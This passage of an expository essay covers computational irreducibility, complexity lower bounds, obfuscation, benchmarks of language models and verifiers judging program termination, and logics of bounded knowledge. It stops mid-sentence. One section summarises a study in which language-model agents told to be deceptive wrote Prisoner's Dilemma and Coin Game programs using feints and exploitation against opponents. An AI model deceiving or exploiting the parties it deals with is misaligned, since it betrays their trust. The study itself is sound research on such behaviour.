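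*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offers $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column of centre cells. One is whether finding the n-th cell always takes effort at least proportional to n, and this still seems to be open. Wolfram shows that the column's apparent randomness proves little. He found a four-colour rule whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps one colour for at least a million more. Another rule produces a column that never becomes periodic, yet its n-th cell depends only on whether the binary form of n has an odd or even number of 1s, which takes very little time to check.

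In *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, Rowland (2006) proved that part of Rule 30's pattern is nested, but found no obvious regularity that would give the n-th term of a related sequence in less than exponential time.

### Computational irreducibility and its critics

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its n-th stage is to go through all the earlier ones. He thinks this is common even among very simple programs.

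*Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out a problem with the definition. Someone might reach stage n by going through stages only slightly different from the real ones, and intuitively that isn't a shortcut. For example, a program could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped and swap them back at the end. It never computes most of the original rows, but it saves no time.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, propose a more robust definition. Roughly, a process is irreducible if every program that computes its n-th stage has to follow approximately the same path as a program that computes all the stages in order. They prove that no program can compute the n-th stage of such a process faster than by simulating it. This is the result Wolfram wanted, but someone still has to show that a given process meets the definition. A proof of this for the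 centre column of Rule 30 would answer the prize question, because printing n cells takes at least n steps.

Other criticisms are harder to answer with a definition. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents the problem. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) asks whether Wolfram's principle means that no shortcut exists or only that nobody knows one in general.

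Even an irreducible process may have many properties that are easy to prove. In 1986, Erica Jen proved that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic, without simulating the infinitely many steps this covers. So irreducibility, where it holds, applies to finding the exact state at step n, and some other questions about the program may still be answerable.

### Pi and missing lower bounds

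A shortcut may exist even if nobody has found one. For example, in 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered what became the method of Bailey and colleagues, which computes the n-th digit of pi without computing all the earlier ones. Wolfram notes that until the 1990s people assumed this was impossible.

Wolfram says that finding the n-th digit still takes effort at least proportional to n, because the calculation needs n-digit precision. That reason doesn't apply to the method of Bailey and colleagues, which works with short numbers and is slow only because it adds so many terms. Nobody has proved that every method must be slow. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* lists as an open question whether anyone can even guess the n-th digit better than chance in less than linear time.

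A proof that finding the n-th binary digit takes about n steps would settle a famous open problem. It would show that P, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time, is smaller than PSPACE, the class solvable with polynomial memory. The number n has only about log n digits, so n steps is exponential in the length of the input. But Chee Yap showed in 2010 that memory proportional to log n is enough to find the digit. The problem would therefore be solvable with little memory but not in polynomial time.

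All of this concerns the digit at position n for every n. Growth rates don't apply to the googolth digit alone, and *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* makes the general point that a machine with one fixed input has no time complexity class. Proof length does apply to a single program, and sometimes it gives a definite answer:

```
1  go through every proof in Peano Arithmetic shorter than 10^100 symbols
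2  if one of them proves "this program prints 0", print 1
3  otherwise print 0
```

(A program can refer to its own text by a standard trick, which Aaronson illustrates with the instruction to print a sentence twice, the second time in quotes.)

If such a short proof existed, the program would find it and print 1, so Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. Assuming Peano Arithmetic is sound, there is no such proof and the program prints 0. The finished run also proves this, but that proof is absurdly long. An agent that accepts only Peano Arithmetic and can write fewer than 10^100 symbols can't prove what the program prints, but a reader who also trusts that the system is sound can prove it in a few lines, as above. The work needed to prove that a search found nothing becomes important later, when agents search for proofs about one another.

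### Functions with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For each program that solves such a problem, another one is exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. A problem's difficulty therefore can't always be defined as the running time of the fastest program that solves it.

Aaronson sketches a construction that works roughly as follows. Let t(n) = 2^t(n−1), which grows extremely fast, and number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Define a function f one value at a time. To choose f(n), look among the first n programs for any not yet crossed off that halt on input n within t(n−i) steps, where i is the program's number. If there are any, take the lowest-numbered one, make f(n) differ from its output, and cross it off. Otherwise, let f(n) = 0.

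A program that computes f is never crossed off. If program i took at most t(n−i) steps on infinitely many inputs, it would eventually be crossed off. So if program i computes f, it must take more than t(n−i) steps on all but finitely many inputs.

A faster program can store a table of which of the first k programs ever get crossed off, and when. It can then ignore those k programs and simulate only the later ones, for at most t(n−k−1) steps each. Each reduction of 1 in the argument of t removes an exponential, so with a large enough k the new program is faster than program i by any chosen amount. The same method can speed up the new program, and so on forever.

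But no algorithm can produce the right table for every k. The table is finite, so the faster program exists, but confirming that program 7 never gets crossed off would require checking infinitely many inputs. This is like the pair of programs that print "yes" and "no", where one is correct but nobody knows which. The faster program also may not help an agent with one input and a fixed budget, since the speedup may begin only at inputs far larger than the agent's.

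For more ordinary problems, people may not know whether the best method so far is the best possible. The obvious way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and Coppersmith and Winograd later lowered it to 2.376. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published a claimed proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. OpenAI also claimed a faster Fourier transform than the standard method, which had not been beaten in over 60 years. If these results hold up, sixty years without a better algorithm is weaker evidence that none exists than it seemed.

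### What depends on P ≠ NP

Many claims that a question takes too long to answer depend on an unproven assumption, such as P ≠ NP. An example is the question "does this program print D on some n-bit input?", for programs that halt within a polynomial number of steps. If someone supplies the input, an agent can check a "yes" by running the program on it, but finding that input may take up to 2^n tries. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, and this question is among the hardest in NP. It has a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if every problem in NP has one, which is what P = NP means.

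Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers think P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Lower bounds for natural problems are generally very hard to prove. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a new one, hidden in OpenAI's matrix preprint, for checking whether a list contains duplicates using general Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. It is slightly larger than the previous best bounds for comparable problems, which were only proportional to the input length. Independent specialists have not yet confirmed the new bound.

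OpenAI and Anthropic also published separate claimed proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials, on 23 November 2026. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP. Both claimed proofs come with proofs in Lean, but RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* says they still need independent expert review.

Stronger assumptions are riskier. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying logical constraints, takes exponential time in the number of variables. In *Another AI Breakthrough*, Twyman relays a chatbot's account of an OpenAI algorithm, under review, that would refute the hypothesis. This is a weak source for a big claim, but treating the hypothesis as settled would be unwise until the review is done.

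### Hard in the worst case, hard in practice

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would only show that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, and those inputs might be so rare that nobody ever encounters one. In the five-state Busy Beaver project, for example, only thirteen machines needed individual proofs.

How hard a problem is depends greatly on how the instance is chosen. Half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2, so finding a factor of a large number is often easy, although the problem is known for being hard. Cryptographers get hard cases by multiplying two large primes chosen at random.

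Cryptographers need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. More precisely, an efficient algorithm given the output for a random input has at most a negligible chance of finding any input that produces that output. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the converse is true.

One-way functions would let a programmer hide a fact about behaviour in perfectly readable code. They can be used to build a pseudorandom generator G, which turns a 100-bit seed into 200 bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. (Strictly, the guarantee is about what happens as these lengths grow.) Consider this program:

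```
1  read a 100-bit number x
2  if G(x) = y, print D; otherwise print 0
```

Here y is a 200-bit number in the program's text. If the programmer made y by running G on a secret seed, the program prints D when it reaches that seed. If the programmer chose y by tossing 200 coins, the program almost certainly never prints D, because G reaches at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible values. A reader who could tell the two programs apart could tell G's output from coin tosses. Trying every seed takes as many rounds as the 100-bit counter, but this time reading the text doesn't reveal the answer.

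| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm decides halting within t steps, with t in binary | proved |
| Some computable functions have no fastest program | proved |
| No polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a fast program ever prints D on n-bit inputs | true exactly if P ≠ NP |
| Efficient readers can't tell whether y came from a seed or from coins | true for a suitable G if one-way functions exist |
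| Finding the n-th binary digit of pi takes about n steps | unproven; would imply P ≠ PSPACE |
| Finding the n-th centre cell of Rule 30 takes at least about n steps | unproven |

### Obfuscation

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but its text is hard to understand. Ideally, someone with the text would learn no more than someone who could only run the program on inputs of their choice. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak et al., 2001) proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

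Their main idea is a program that gives something away when it reads its own text. Choose a random 100-bit password and a random 100-bit secret s, and write them into this program:

```
1  read a bit b and a text x
2  if b = 0: print s if x is the password, otherwise print 0
3  if b = 1: run x as a program on the input (0, password) for a limited time;
   print 1 if it prints s, otherwise print 0
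```

A decoy program could be identical except that line 2 always prints 0. Someone who can only run the program has almost no chance of telling which one they have, because they would have to guess the password or supply a program that happens to print s.

Someone who has the program's text can feed it back to the program with b = 1, without understanding the code. The real program runs its own text, gets s and prints 1, while the decoy prints 0. This works for any rewriting of the text that preserves the program's behaviour without slowing it down too much.

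(Circuits have inputs of fixed length and can't simply read their own description, so Barak and his co-authors needed a more complicated argument for them.)

Despite this result, some programs can hide a secret from an efficient reader. The program with G and y does so without any obfuscation, if suitable generators exist. Barak and his co-authors also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient reader can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. If the summing loop and the formula n(n+1)/2 were written as circuits of equal size for inputs of fixed length, this kind of obfuscation would hide which method the programmer used.

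Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate construction of indistinguishability obfuscation in 2013. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built one whose security follows from a few assumptions that cryptographers were already studying for other reasons. These assumptions are all unproven and stronger than P ≠ NP. The obfuscated programs are enormous, so the constructions remain mostly theoretical.

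Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't hide facts about behaviour by itself. If P = NP, an obfuscator can achieve it easily by printing the alphabetically first circuit of a given size that computes the same function, and a reader can then analyse that circuit in polynomial time. Sahai and Brent Waters combined it with one-way functions to show how to publish an encryption program that contains a secret key. Anyone can run the program, but no efficient reader can use it to decrypt messages. A conjecture about reversible circuits, discussed later, is that surprising behaviour must have a short explanation, even if nobody can find it.

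### A checklist for "out of reach"

These steps are worth going through before claiming that an agent can't learn some fact about a program within its budget. The example is the googolth binary digit of pi.

1. **Say whether the claim is about one fact or a class of questions.** The googolth digit is one fact, so a theorem about growth rates doesn't settle it.
2. **Fix the budget and what counts as an answer.** Give a number of steps on a particular kind of machine, or a number of symbols in a particular proof system. Also say whether the agent must justify its answer, because a coin toss gets a binary digit right half the time.
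3. **Look for a shortcut in the text.** The 100-bit counter takes trillions of years to run and a few seconds to understand.
4. **Work out the cost of the best known method for this input.** For pi it is about 2.5 × 10^99 terms. "Exponential" isn't enough, since an exponential algorithm may be fast on a small input and a polynomial one may be hopeless on a large one.
5. **Say why there is no faster method.** This could be a theorem, a named assumption such as P ≠ NP, or the fact that people have looked and failed. For pi it is the last of these, and the claim should carry a date.
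6. **Check who chose the program.** An opponent can pick the worst case. For a program from somewhere else, worst-case hardness may be irrelevant, and the claim needs evidence about typical programs from that source.
7. **Ask what else the agent has.** A stored table, a stronger axiom or a proof supplied by the programmer can make the answer cheap. Anyone who had already computed the googolth digit could simply tell the agent what it is, although the agent would have to trust them.

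## Measuring how much tools and language models infer from code

Worst-case theorems leave open how much a real reader can work out about ordinary programs, and the only way to find out is to test some readers. Here is a program from one such test, slightly simplified:

```
1  read a whole number x
2  while x is even: x = x + 2
3  stop
```

This program does not stop on every input. By a parity argument like the earlier one, it runs for ever from any even x. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, showed language models this example and then asked them whether each of 2,328 other programs, all written in C, stops on every input.

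### Building the test

The tester needs programs whose behaviour is known. If the question is what a program prints, the tester can run it to find out. If the answer is "runs for ever", someone has to prove it, so the test can't include programs for which nobody knows whether they halt, such as the six-state cryptids. A tester who wants hard cases can construct them, for instance by generating y from a secret seed in the program that compares G(x) with y.

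A language model with an interpreter could run the code, so testers have to withhold the interpreter. The model can still trace the program's execution step by step in writing, but a budget limits how far it gets. For models the budget is usually a number of tokens (the word fragments they read and write), and for conventional tools it is processor time and memory.

Scoring rules affect how sure a reader should be before answering. The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) gives 2 points for correctly answering that a program always terminates, 1 for correctly answering that it can run forever, and 0 for "unknown". Wrongly answering "can run forever" loses 16 points, and wrongly answering "terminates" loses 32. A reader who assigns probability p to a program terminating expects 2p − 32(1 − p) points for answering "terminates", which is positive only if p is above 16/17, or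 about 94%. The threshold for "can run forever" is the same, provided the supporting evidence passes its check. On the 2026 tasks, a reader who always answered "terminates" would be right 63% of the time but lose almost 23,000 points before weighting.

The last problem is that a model may have seen the programs, or their answers, in training. Testers can rename everything, remove comments, or change a detail that matters. The prompt in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025), for example, contains two Python programs that differ in whether they put the rest of a word in lower or upper case. The lower-case one resembles Python's standard function for capitalising a word, so a model that relied on the resemblance would get the other program wrong.

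### How far termination provers get

Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report the 2026 results of SV-COMP. The main termination category had 2,146 C programs, of which 1,346 always terminate. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. The three best tools did as follows:

| Tool (2026) | Solved | Correct, evidence not confirmed | Wrong | No accepted answer | Score (maximum 3,734) |
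|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 162 | 1 | 203 | 3,368 |
| UAutomizer | 1,558 (73%) | 5 | 0 | 583 | 2,616 |
| AProVE | 1,011 (47%) | 42 | 0 | 1,093 | 2,077 |

The "evidence" is a witness, a description of an endless run, and a separate program checks it. Tools had to supply a witness for "can run for ever" but not for "terminates", because few checkers can handle termination proofs yet. So a tool can get full marks for "terminates" without proving it. Sultan and colleagues say PROTON falls back on "high-confidence" termination checks, which are weaker than proofs, though it never wrongly answered "terminates" in this category.

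Some tools are less reliable. SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) lists a score of −994 for Graves-CPA, an older tool without active support. It earned 1,677 points on 2,112 of the programs but −115 on the other 34, which involve bit-level arithmetic. The scoring weights the four subcategories equally, so those 34 programs brought the total below zero.

These percentages probably overstate how well the tools would do on unfamiliar code. The programs are public, and during a training phase the organisers run each tool on them and publish the results. Developers can then fix their tools and resubmit. Teams also choose which categories to enter.

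The ranking also depends heavily on where the programs come from. On 215 termination tasks from Linux device drivers, which form a separate category, UAutomizer scored 201 out of 257 points and PROTON scored 37. On 32 tasks involving uthash, a library for storing data in tables, PROTON scored 54 out of 64 and UAutomizer scored 0.

So one tool's failure is not a lower bound for all readers, since another tool may settle the same program with the same budget.

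### Language models on the same question

Sultan and colleagues tested five models on the termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025, collecting 20 answers per program from each model. These tasks overlap in kind with the 2026 tasks but have a different maximum score, 4,079. One scoring method used a single answer picked at random. The other used ten answers. If all the "terminates" or "can run for ever" answers among the ten agreed, that answer was scored. Otherwise, the result was "unknown".

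| Model (release year) | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers | Correct "can run for ever" answers with a confirmed witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 2,737 | 3,448 | 41% |
| CWM (2025) | 1,491 | 3,129 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 225 | 2,895 | 25% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | −5,145 | 546 | 27% |

In the 2025 competition PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219. With ten answers, then, the best two models would have come between PROTON and UAutomizer, without any special training for the task. (These models are now old, and the scores are a poor guide to what the newest ones can do.)

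The single-answer scores are much less impressive. GPT-4o scored far worse than a program that always prints "unknown". The prompt warned all the models that wrong answers would lose points and recommended answering "unknown" when in doubt, but most of them rarely did. Qwen3-32B answered "unknown" only 2% of the time, yet its ten answers failed to agree on 23% of the programs. Checking whether repeated answers agreed measured its confidence better than asking it to abstain.

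The language models also used more computing resources than the tools. The tools ran on four ordinary processor cores, whereas the models ran on specialised hardware and gave ten answers each. However, Sultan and colleagues checked witnesses with only one validator, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so the models' scores may be slightly too low.

The models did worst in the witness column. GPT-5 was usually right that a program could run for ever, but more than half the time it failed to support this with a witness that passed. Its witnesses were all in the correct format, so the errors were in the content.

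Sultan and colleagues also tried an easier kind of evidence, a condition describing exactly which inputs make the program run for ever. For the program at the start of the section, the condition is "x is even". Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the condition right 87% of the time on 40 short programs, and 77% of the time on 40 others involving squares or products. But on the first 40 it also got the ordinary witness right 80% of the time, about twice its rate on the full set. This suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from the longer, more complicated programs in the full set rather than from the witness format.

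Every model scored lower on longer programs. The programs GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged about 4,400 tokens, while those it wrongly judged to terminate averaged about 13,500. It also made mistakes more often on programs with several threads, which run parts of the code at the same time. Sultan and colleagues do not claim that length causes the errors, since long programs differ from short ones in other ways.

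Sultan and colleagues think it's unlikely that the models just remembered the answers, because the models could state conditions in a format that doesn't appear online, and because renaming variables and functions didn't hurt their performance. But the renaming test used a different set of programs, and a model could remember some answers while working out others. Sultan and colleagues leave a proper test with rewritten and newly generated programs to future work.

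### Predicting the output, and counting the steps

Output prediction is easier to grade. The tester gives the model a program and an input, asks what the program will output, and compares the answer with the output of a real run. Many studies use CRUXEval, a collection of short Python functions.

*What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (March 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on CruxEval. The model got 37.8% of outputs right without extra training and 49.3% after training on examples of correct outputs. Training on execution traces, which list the variables' values as the program runs, helped considerably more. Some versions learned to predict the program's state one line at a time, and others could jump up to ten lines ahead. To reach the correct result, a version that could jump needed about 35% as many predictions as one that went line by line.

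*CWM* (October 2025), the paper on the model of that name, also compares writing out a full trace with other ways of answering. On CruxEval, traces were competitive with ordinary written reasoning. With a trace, a tester can also check each intermediate state and find where the model went wrong.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (April 2026) counted the decisions on each run, such as whether to enter a loop again or which branch of an "if" to take. Accuracy was generally lower on runs with more decisions, and it dropped significantly by the third decision. But the overall effect was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.129. If you pick one wrong prediction and one right one at random, the wrong one comes from the run with more decisions about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, however, did not fall as the number of decisions rose.

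CruxEval functions are short, so this result doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro could follow a run with a million decisions. The number of decisions is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, as the 100-bit counter shows. A model can answer at once if it spots the shortcut, but it can't realistically finish writing out a trace of that run. To separate tracing from spotting shortcuts, a test would need pairs of programs with equally long runs, where only one has a shortcut.

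### Reading strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A reader may need to predict a program it is about to play against. In an open-source game, the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it acts. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (December 2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied how well language models read and write such programs.

Their reading test, SPARC, uses 239 strategies from Axelrod, a public Python library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the strategies to get the correct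 answers.

They tested 12 models on three versions of the code. The first was the original, the second had no comments or informative class names, and the third replaced every name with a meaningless string. Some of the results:

| Model and prompt | Original | Masked | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
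| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, step by step | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Mistral Small, answer at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The best models lost only a few points without the names, so they weren't relying on a label like "TitForTat". They may still have recognised the structure of well-known strategies, because the library and the literature about it are public. GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 points, so names matter for some weaker models.

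Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code nearly doubled when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Its accuracy without that instruction was therefore not a limit on what the model could do, let alone on what any reader could do.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 88% figure. SPARC has no option to answer "unknown", and anyone who always gave the more common answer would get at least half the strategies right without reading the code. Some strategies also make random choices, and the models did significantly worse on these. Part of that gap is due to chance, because even a perfect reader would often mispredict a particular run. For example, a strategy that defects with a 5% chance in each round cooperates for all ten rounds about 60% of the time.

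### Writing programs that read programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pairing played ten matches of ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs played a ten-round game. The programs also received each other's current source code. Before writing its next program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one and the record of play.

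The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. In the Coin Game, a player gets 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour, but loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. The three kinds of agent differed only in their instructions. One kind simply maximised its own score, the "cooperative" kind did so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the "deceptive" kind could mislead its opponent through its code.

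All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. The deceptive agents and the plain maximisers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. The plain maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

To classify the programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o as a judge. It found that cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. These findings depend on GPT-4o reading strategic code correctly, and it was by far the weakest of the models on the termination tasks. (The judge did at least get the agents' written descriptions of their strategies, which the opponents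 never saw.)

Without relying on the judge, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used the opponent's source code. They found that programs relied on the code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents replaced complicated code for parsing the opponent's program with simple rules that respond to the opponent's past moves. In the Coin Game, their programs mostly grew more complex, and one deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move.

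The language models kept reacting to each other. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of programs after the first meta-round had no link to the opponent's previous program. So the models seem to have done most of the reading between games, using code that the opponent could since have replaced, while the programs they submitted made little use of their opponent's current code.

Finally, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated what would happen if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. They started with equal shares of the three kinds and used the standard replicator equation:

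$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[(A\mathbf{x})_i - \mathbf{x}^{\mathsf T}A\mathbf{x}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of kind i, and $A_{ij}$ is the average payoff that kind i earned against kind j. The bracket is kind i's expected payoff minus the population average, so a kind spreads when it earns more than average. In the Coin Game, the plain maximisers took over completely from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of deceptive agents.

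Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The term is generous, because in a program equilibrium no player could gain by submitting a different program. The simulation only compares the average payoffs of agents with three different sets of instructions, and a program outside that group might beat the survivors.

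## Representing an agent that does not know all consequences

The language models that misjudged termination had the full text of each program, which determined the answer, but they failed to work it out. The standard way of modelling knowledge assumes that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows, so it cannot represent this kind of ignorance. Anyone who models a reader of code therefore has to choose a different approach.

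### How possible worlds make an agent omniscient

The standard model of knowledge goes back to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The model represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be as far as the agent can tell. The agent knows a statement if it is true in all of these worlds. For example, someone in a windowless room doesn't know whether it is raining, because it is raining in some of the worlds they consider possible and not in others.

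Now suppose that the agent knows φ, and that φ logically implies ψ:

1. φ is true in every world the agent considers possible.
2. Possible worlds obey the laws of logic, so ψ is true wherever φ is.
3. ψ is therefore true in every world the agent considers possible, which means that the agent knows ψ.

The length of a proof of ψ from φ plays no part in this argument, and that causes trouble for a reader of code. Take this program:

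```
1  n = 8051
2  d = 2
3  while d does not divide n: d = d + 1
4  print d
```

The program prints the smallest factor of 8051 above 1, which is 83, because 8051 = 83 × 97 and both are prime. Suppose an agent knows the program's text and the rules of arithmetic but has time to try divisors only up to 50. The text and the rules imply that the program prints 83, so in the standard model the agent knows this without doing any division. It would also know the factors of a 600-digit product of two primes. Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, credit the example of the two primes to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.

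*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* discusses two ways to model an agent, Alice, and a number n. If n is part of her state, she considers only the actual number possible. If n is not part of her state, she can consider every number possible. Leaving n out doesn't help represent an agent who misses consequences, because it describes someone who hasn't seen the number rather than someone who has seen it but hasn't factored it.

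In *Belief and Incompleteness*, Konolige shows what happens when agents use the standard model to reason about each other. Two computer agents are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules and learns that it does. The first infers that the second must then know whether White has a forced win, because chess is a finite game and its rules determine the answer. The second thinks about it and agrees, so they decide there is no reason to play. But neither agent could ever search the whole game, so the second is wrong even about its own knowledge.

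The standard notion still works as an account of implicit knowledge, which is whatever follows from an agent's information. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi point out that designers of distributed systems ascribe knowledge to machines from the outside, and assuming omniscience does little harm there because no machine has to compute what it "knows". If a designer proves that a machine lacks even implicit knowledge of a secret, no amount of computing will reveal the secret. But an agent that has to act on its knowledge needs explicit knowledge, which is what it has worked out.

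### Lists and awareness sets

The simplest approach is to list the sentences the agent knows and say that it knows nothing else. For the factoring program, the list could contain the four lines of text and "7 does not divide 8051", but not "the program prints 83". Such a list can describe any agent, but modellers must already know what the agent knows to write the list, so they cannot use it to predict that knowledge.

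Awareness models, introduced by Ronald Fagin and Halpern, keep the possible worlds and add an awareness set of sentences. The agent knows a sentence if the sentence is in this set and is true in every world the agent considers possible. A model of the agent with the factoring program has a single world, in which the program prints 83, and an awareness set that omits "the program prints 83".

This gives the right result, but for a slightly odd reason. The agent can understand the question "does it print 83?" If understanding a sentence were enough to put it in the awareness set, the agent would know the answer as soon as someone asked. So the set has to contain roughly what the agent has worked out, which is not what "aware" normally means. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) raises a related problem about prime numbers. In a model with one world, the agent does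 not know that a number is prime, yet never considers it possible that the number isn't prime.

Awareness is a much better model of an agent that lacks a concept. Suppose a reader has never heard of integer overflow, which happens when a number is too big for the memory allotted to it. The modeller can leave every sentence about overflow out of the awareness set, and the reader then neither knows that a loop will overflow nor wonders whether it might.

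This approach also works when the modeller doesn't know how another agent computes. In one of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice doesn't know what algorithm Eve uses, but she can still include some worlds where Eve is aware of the message and some where she isn't, and give each group a probability.

### Impossible worlds

It is more natural to say that the agent with the factoring program considers many outputs possible, although only one of them is. Impossible-worlds models allow this by including worlds that break the laws of logic or arithmetic in the set the agent considers possible. The modeller stipulates which sentences are true in each of these worlds. The agent still knows whatever is true in every world in the set.

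The representation starts with one world for each output from 2 to 8051. The agent has tried every divisor up to 50, so it can discard those outputs, leaving 8,001 worlds. If it remembers that a number with no factor from 2 up to its square root (here just under 90) must be prime, 40 worlds remain, with outputs 51 to 89 and 8051 itself. If it also notices that a smallest factor has to be prime, only 10 remain. Nine of these are impossible, but the agent can't tell which.

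It is hard to explain how an agent that understands multiplication can consider these worlds possible. In the world where the program prints 89, for example, an agent that looked closely would notice that 89 × 90 = 8010 and 89 × 91 = 8099, so 89 doesn't divide 8051.

Halpern and Pucella answer that people describe their worlds implicitly, as everything that meets some condition, instead of building each one in full detail. People then apply a quick test to throw out the obviously impossible worlds. In their treatment of primes, an agent interested in k numbers starts with 2^k worlds, one for each combination of prime and not prime, and leaves multiplication in these worlds unspecified. A test with more resources removes more worlds. The same method works for the factoring program, with trial division up to 50 as the test. The modeller still has to choose the starting set and the test, and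 Halpern and Pucella admit that earlier work had paid little attention to where impossible worlds come from.

### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

Halpern, Moses and Vardi put the computation itself into the model. An agent's local state has two parts, an algorithm A and some data ℓ. Given a sentence φ and the data, A always stops and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written Xφ, if

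$$A(\varphi, \ell) = \text{“Yes”}.$$

"No" means that the agent doesn't know that φ is true, which is weaker than knowing that φ is false. "?" means that the agent can't compute whether it knows φ.

For the factoring program, let A try divisors up to 50. It returns "Yes" for "the program prints a number above 50", "No" for "the program prints 7" and "?" for "the program prints 83". Another agent might have 83 × 97 written down and be able to check that both numbers are prime, so its algorithm can return "Yes" for "the program prints 83". The two agents have the same implicit knowledge of the output, but their algorithms differ.

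Including the algorithm in the agent's state addresses the problem posed by two programs, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". The agent could run either, but Halpern and colleagues argue that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it.

An algorithm is sound if every "Yes" and "No" it returns is correct about the agent's implicit knowledge, and complete if it never returns "?". The model also allows unsound algorithms, but X then describes belief rather than knowledge. Belief is a suitable description for a language model that confidently gives the wrong answer about whether a program terminates.

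The model also represents the agent's time budget, by requiring its algorithm to finish within one round of the system being modelled. The agent has to spread a longer computation over several rounds and record its progress in its state.

This flexibility means that Xφ implies almost nothing about what else the agent knows, unless the modeller restricts the algorithm. The modeller also has to specify an algorithm. Halpern and Pucella complain that this turns "Alice knows that n is prime" into "Alice knows that n is prime according to this particular test", even if nobody knows how Alice actually thinks.

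### Observations and rules of deduction

In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella studies an agent that reasons with explicit rules. The agent explicitly knows whatever it can deduce from its observations using these rules. The logic also includes implicit knowledge, so a modeller can compare the two kinds of knowledge in a single statement.

His example is a standard kind of attacker from computer security, who can split up messages and open encrypted ones if he has the right key, but can't break the encryption. Suppose the attacker has intercepted two things:

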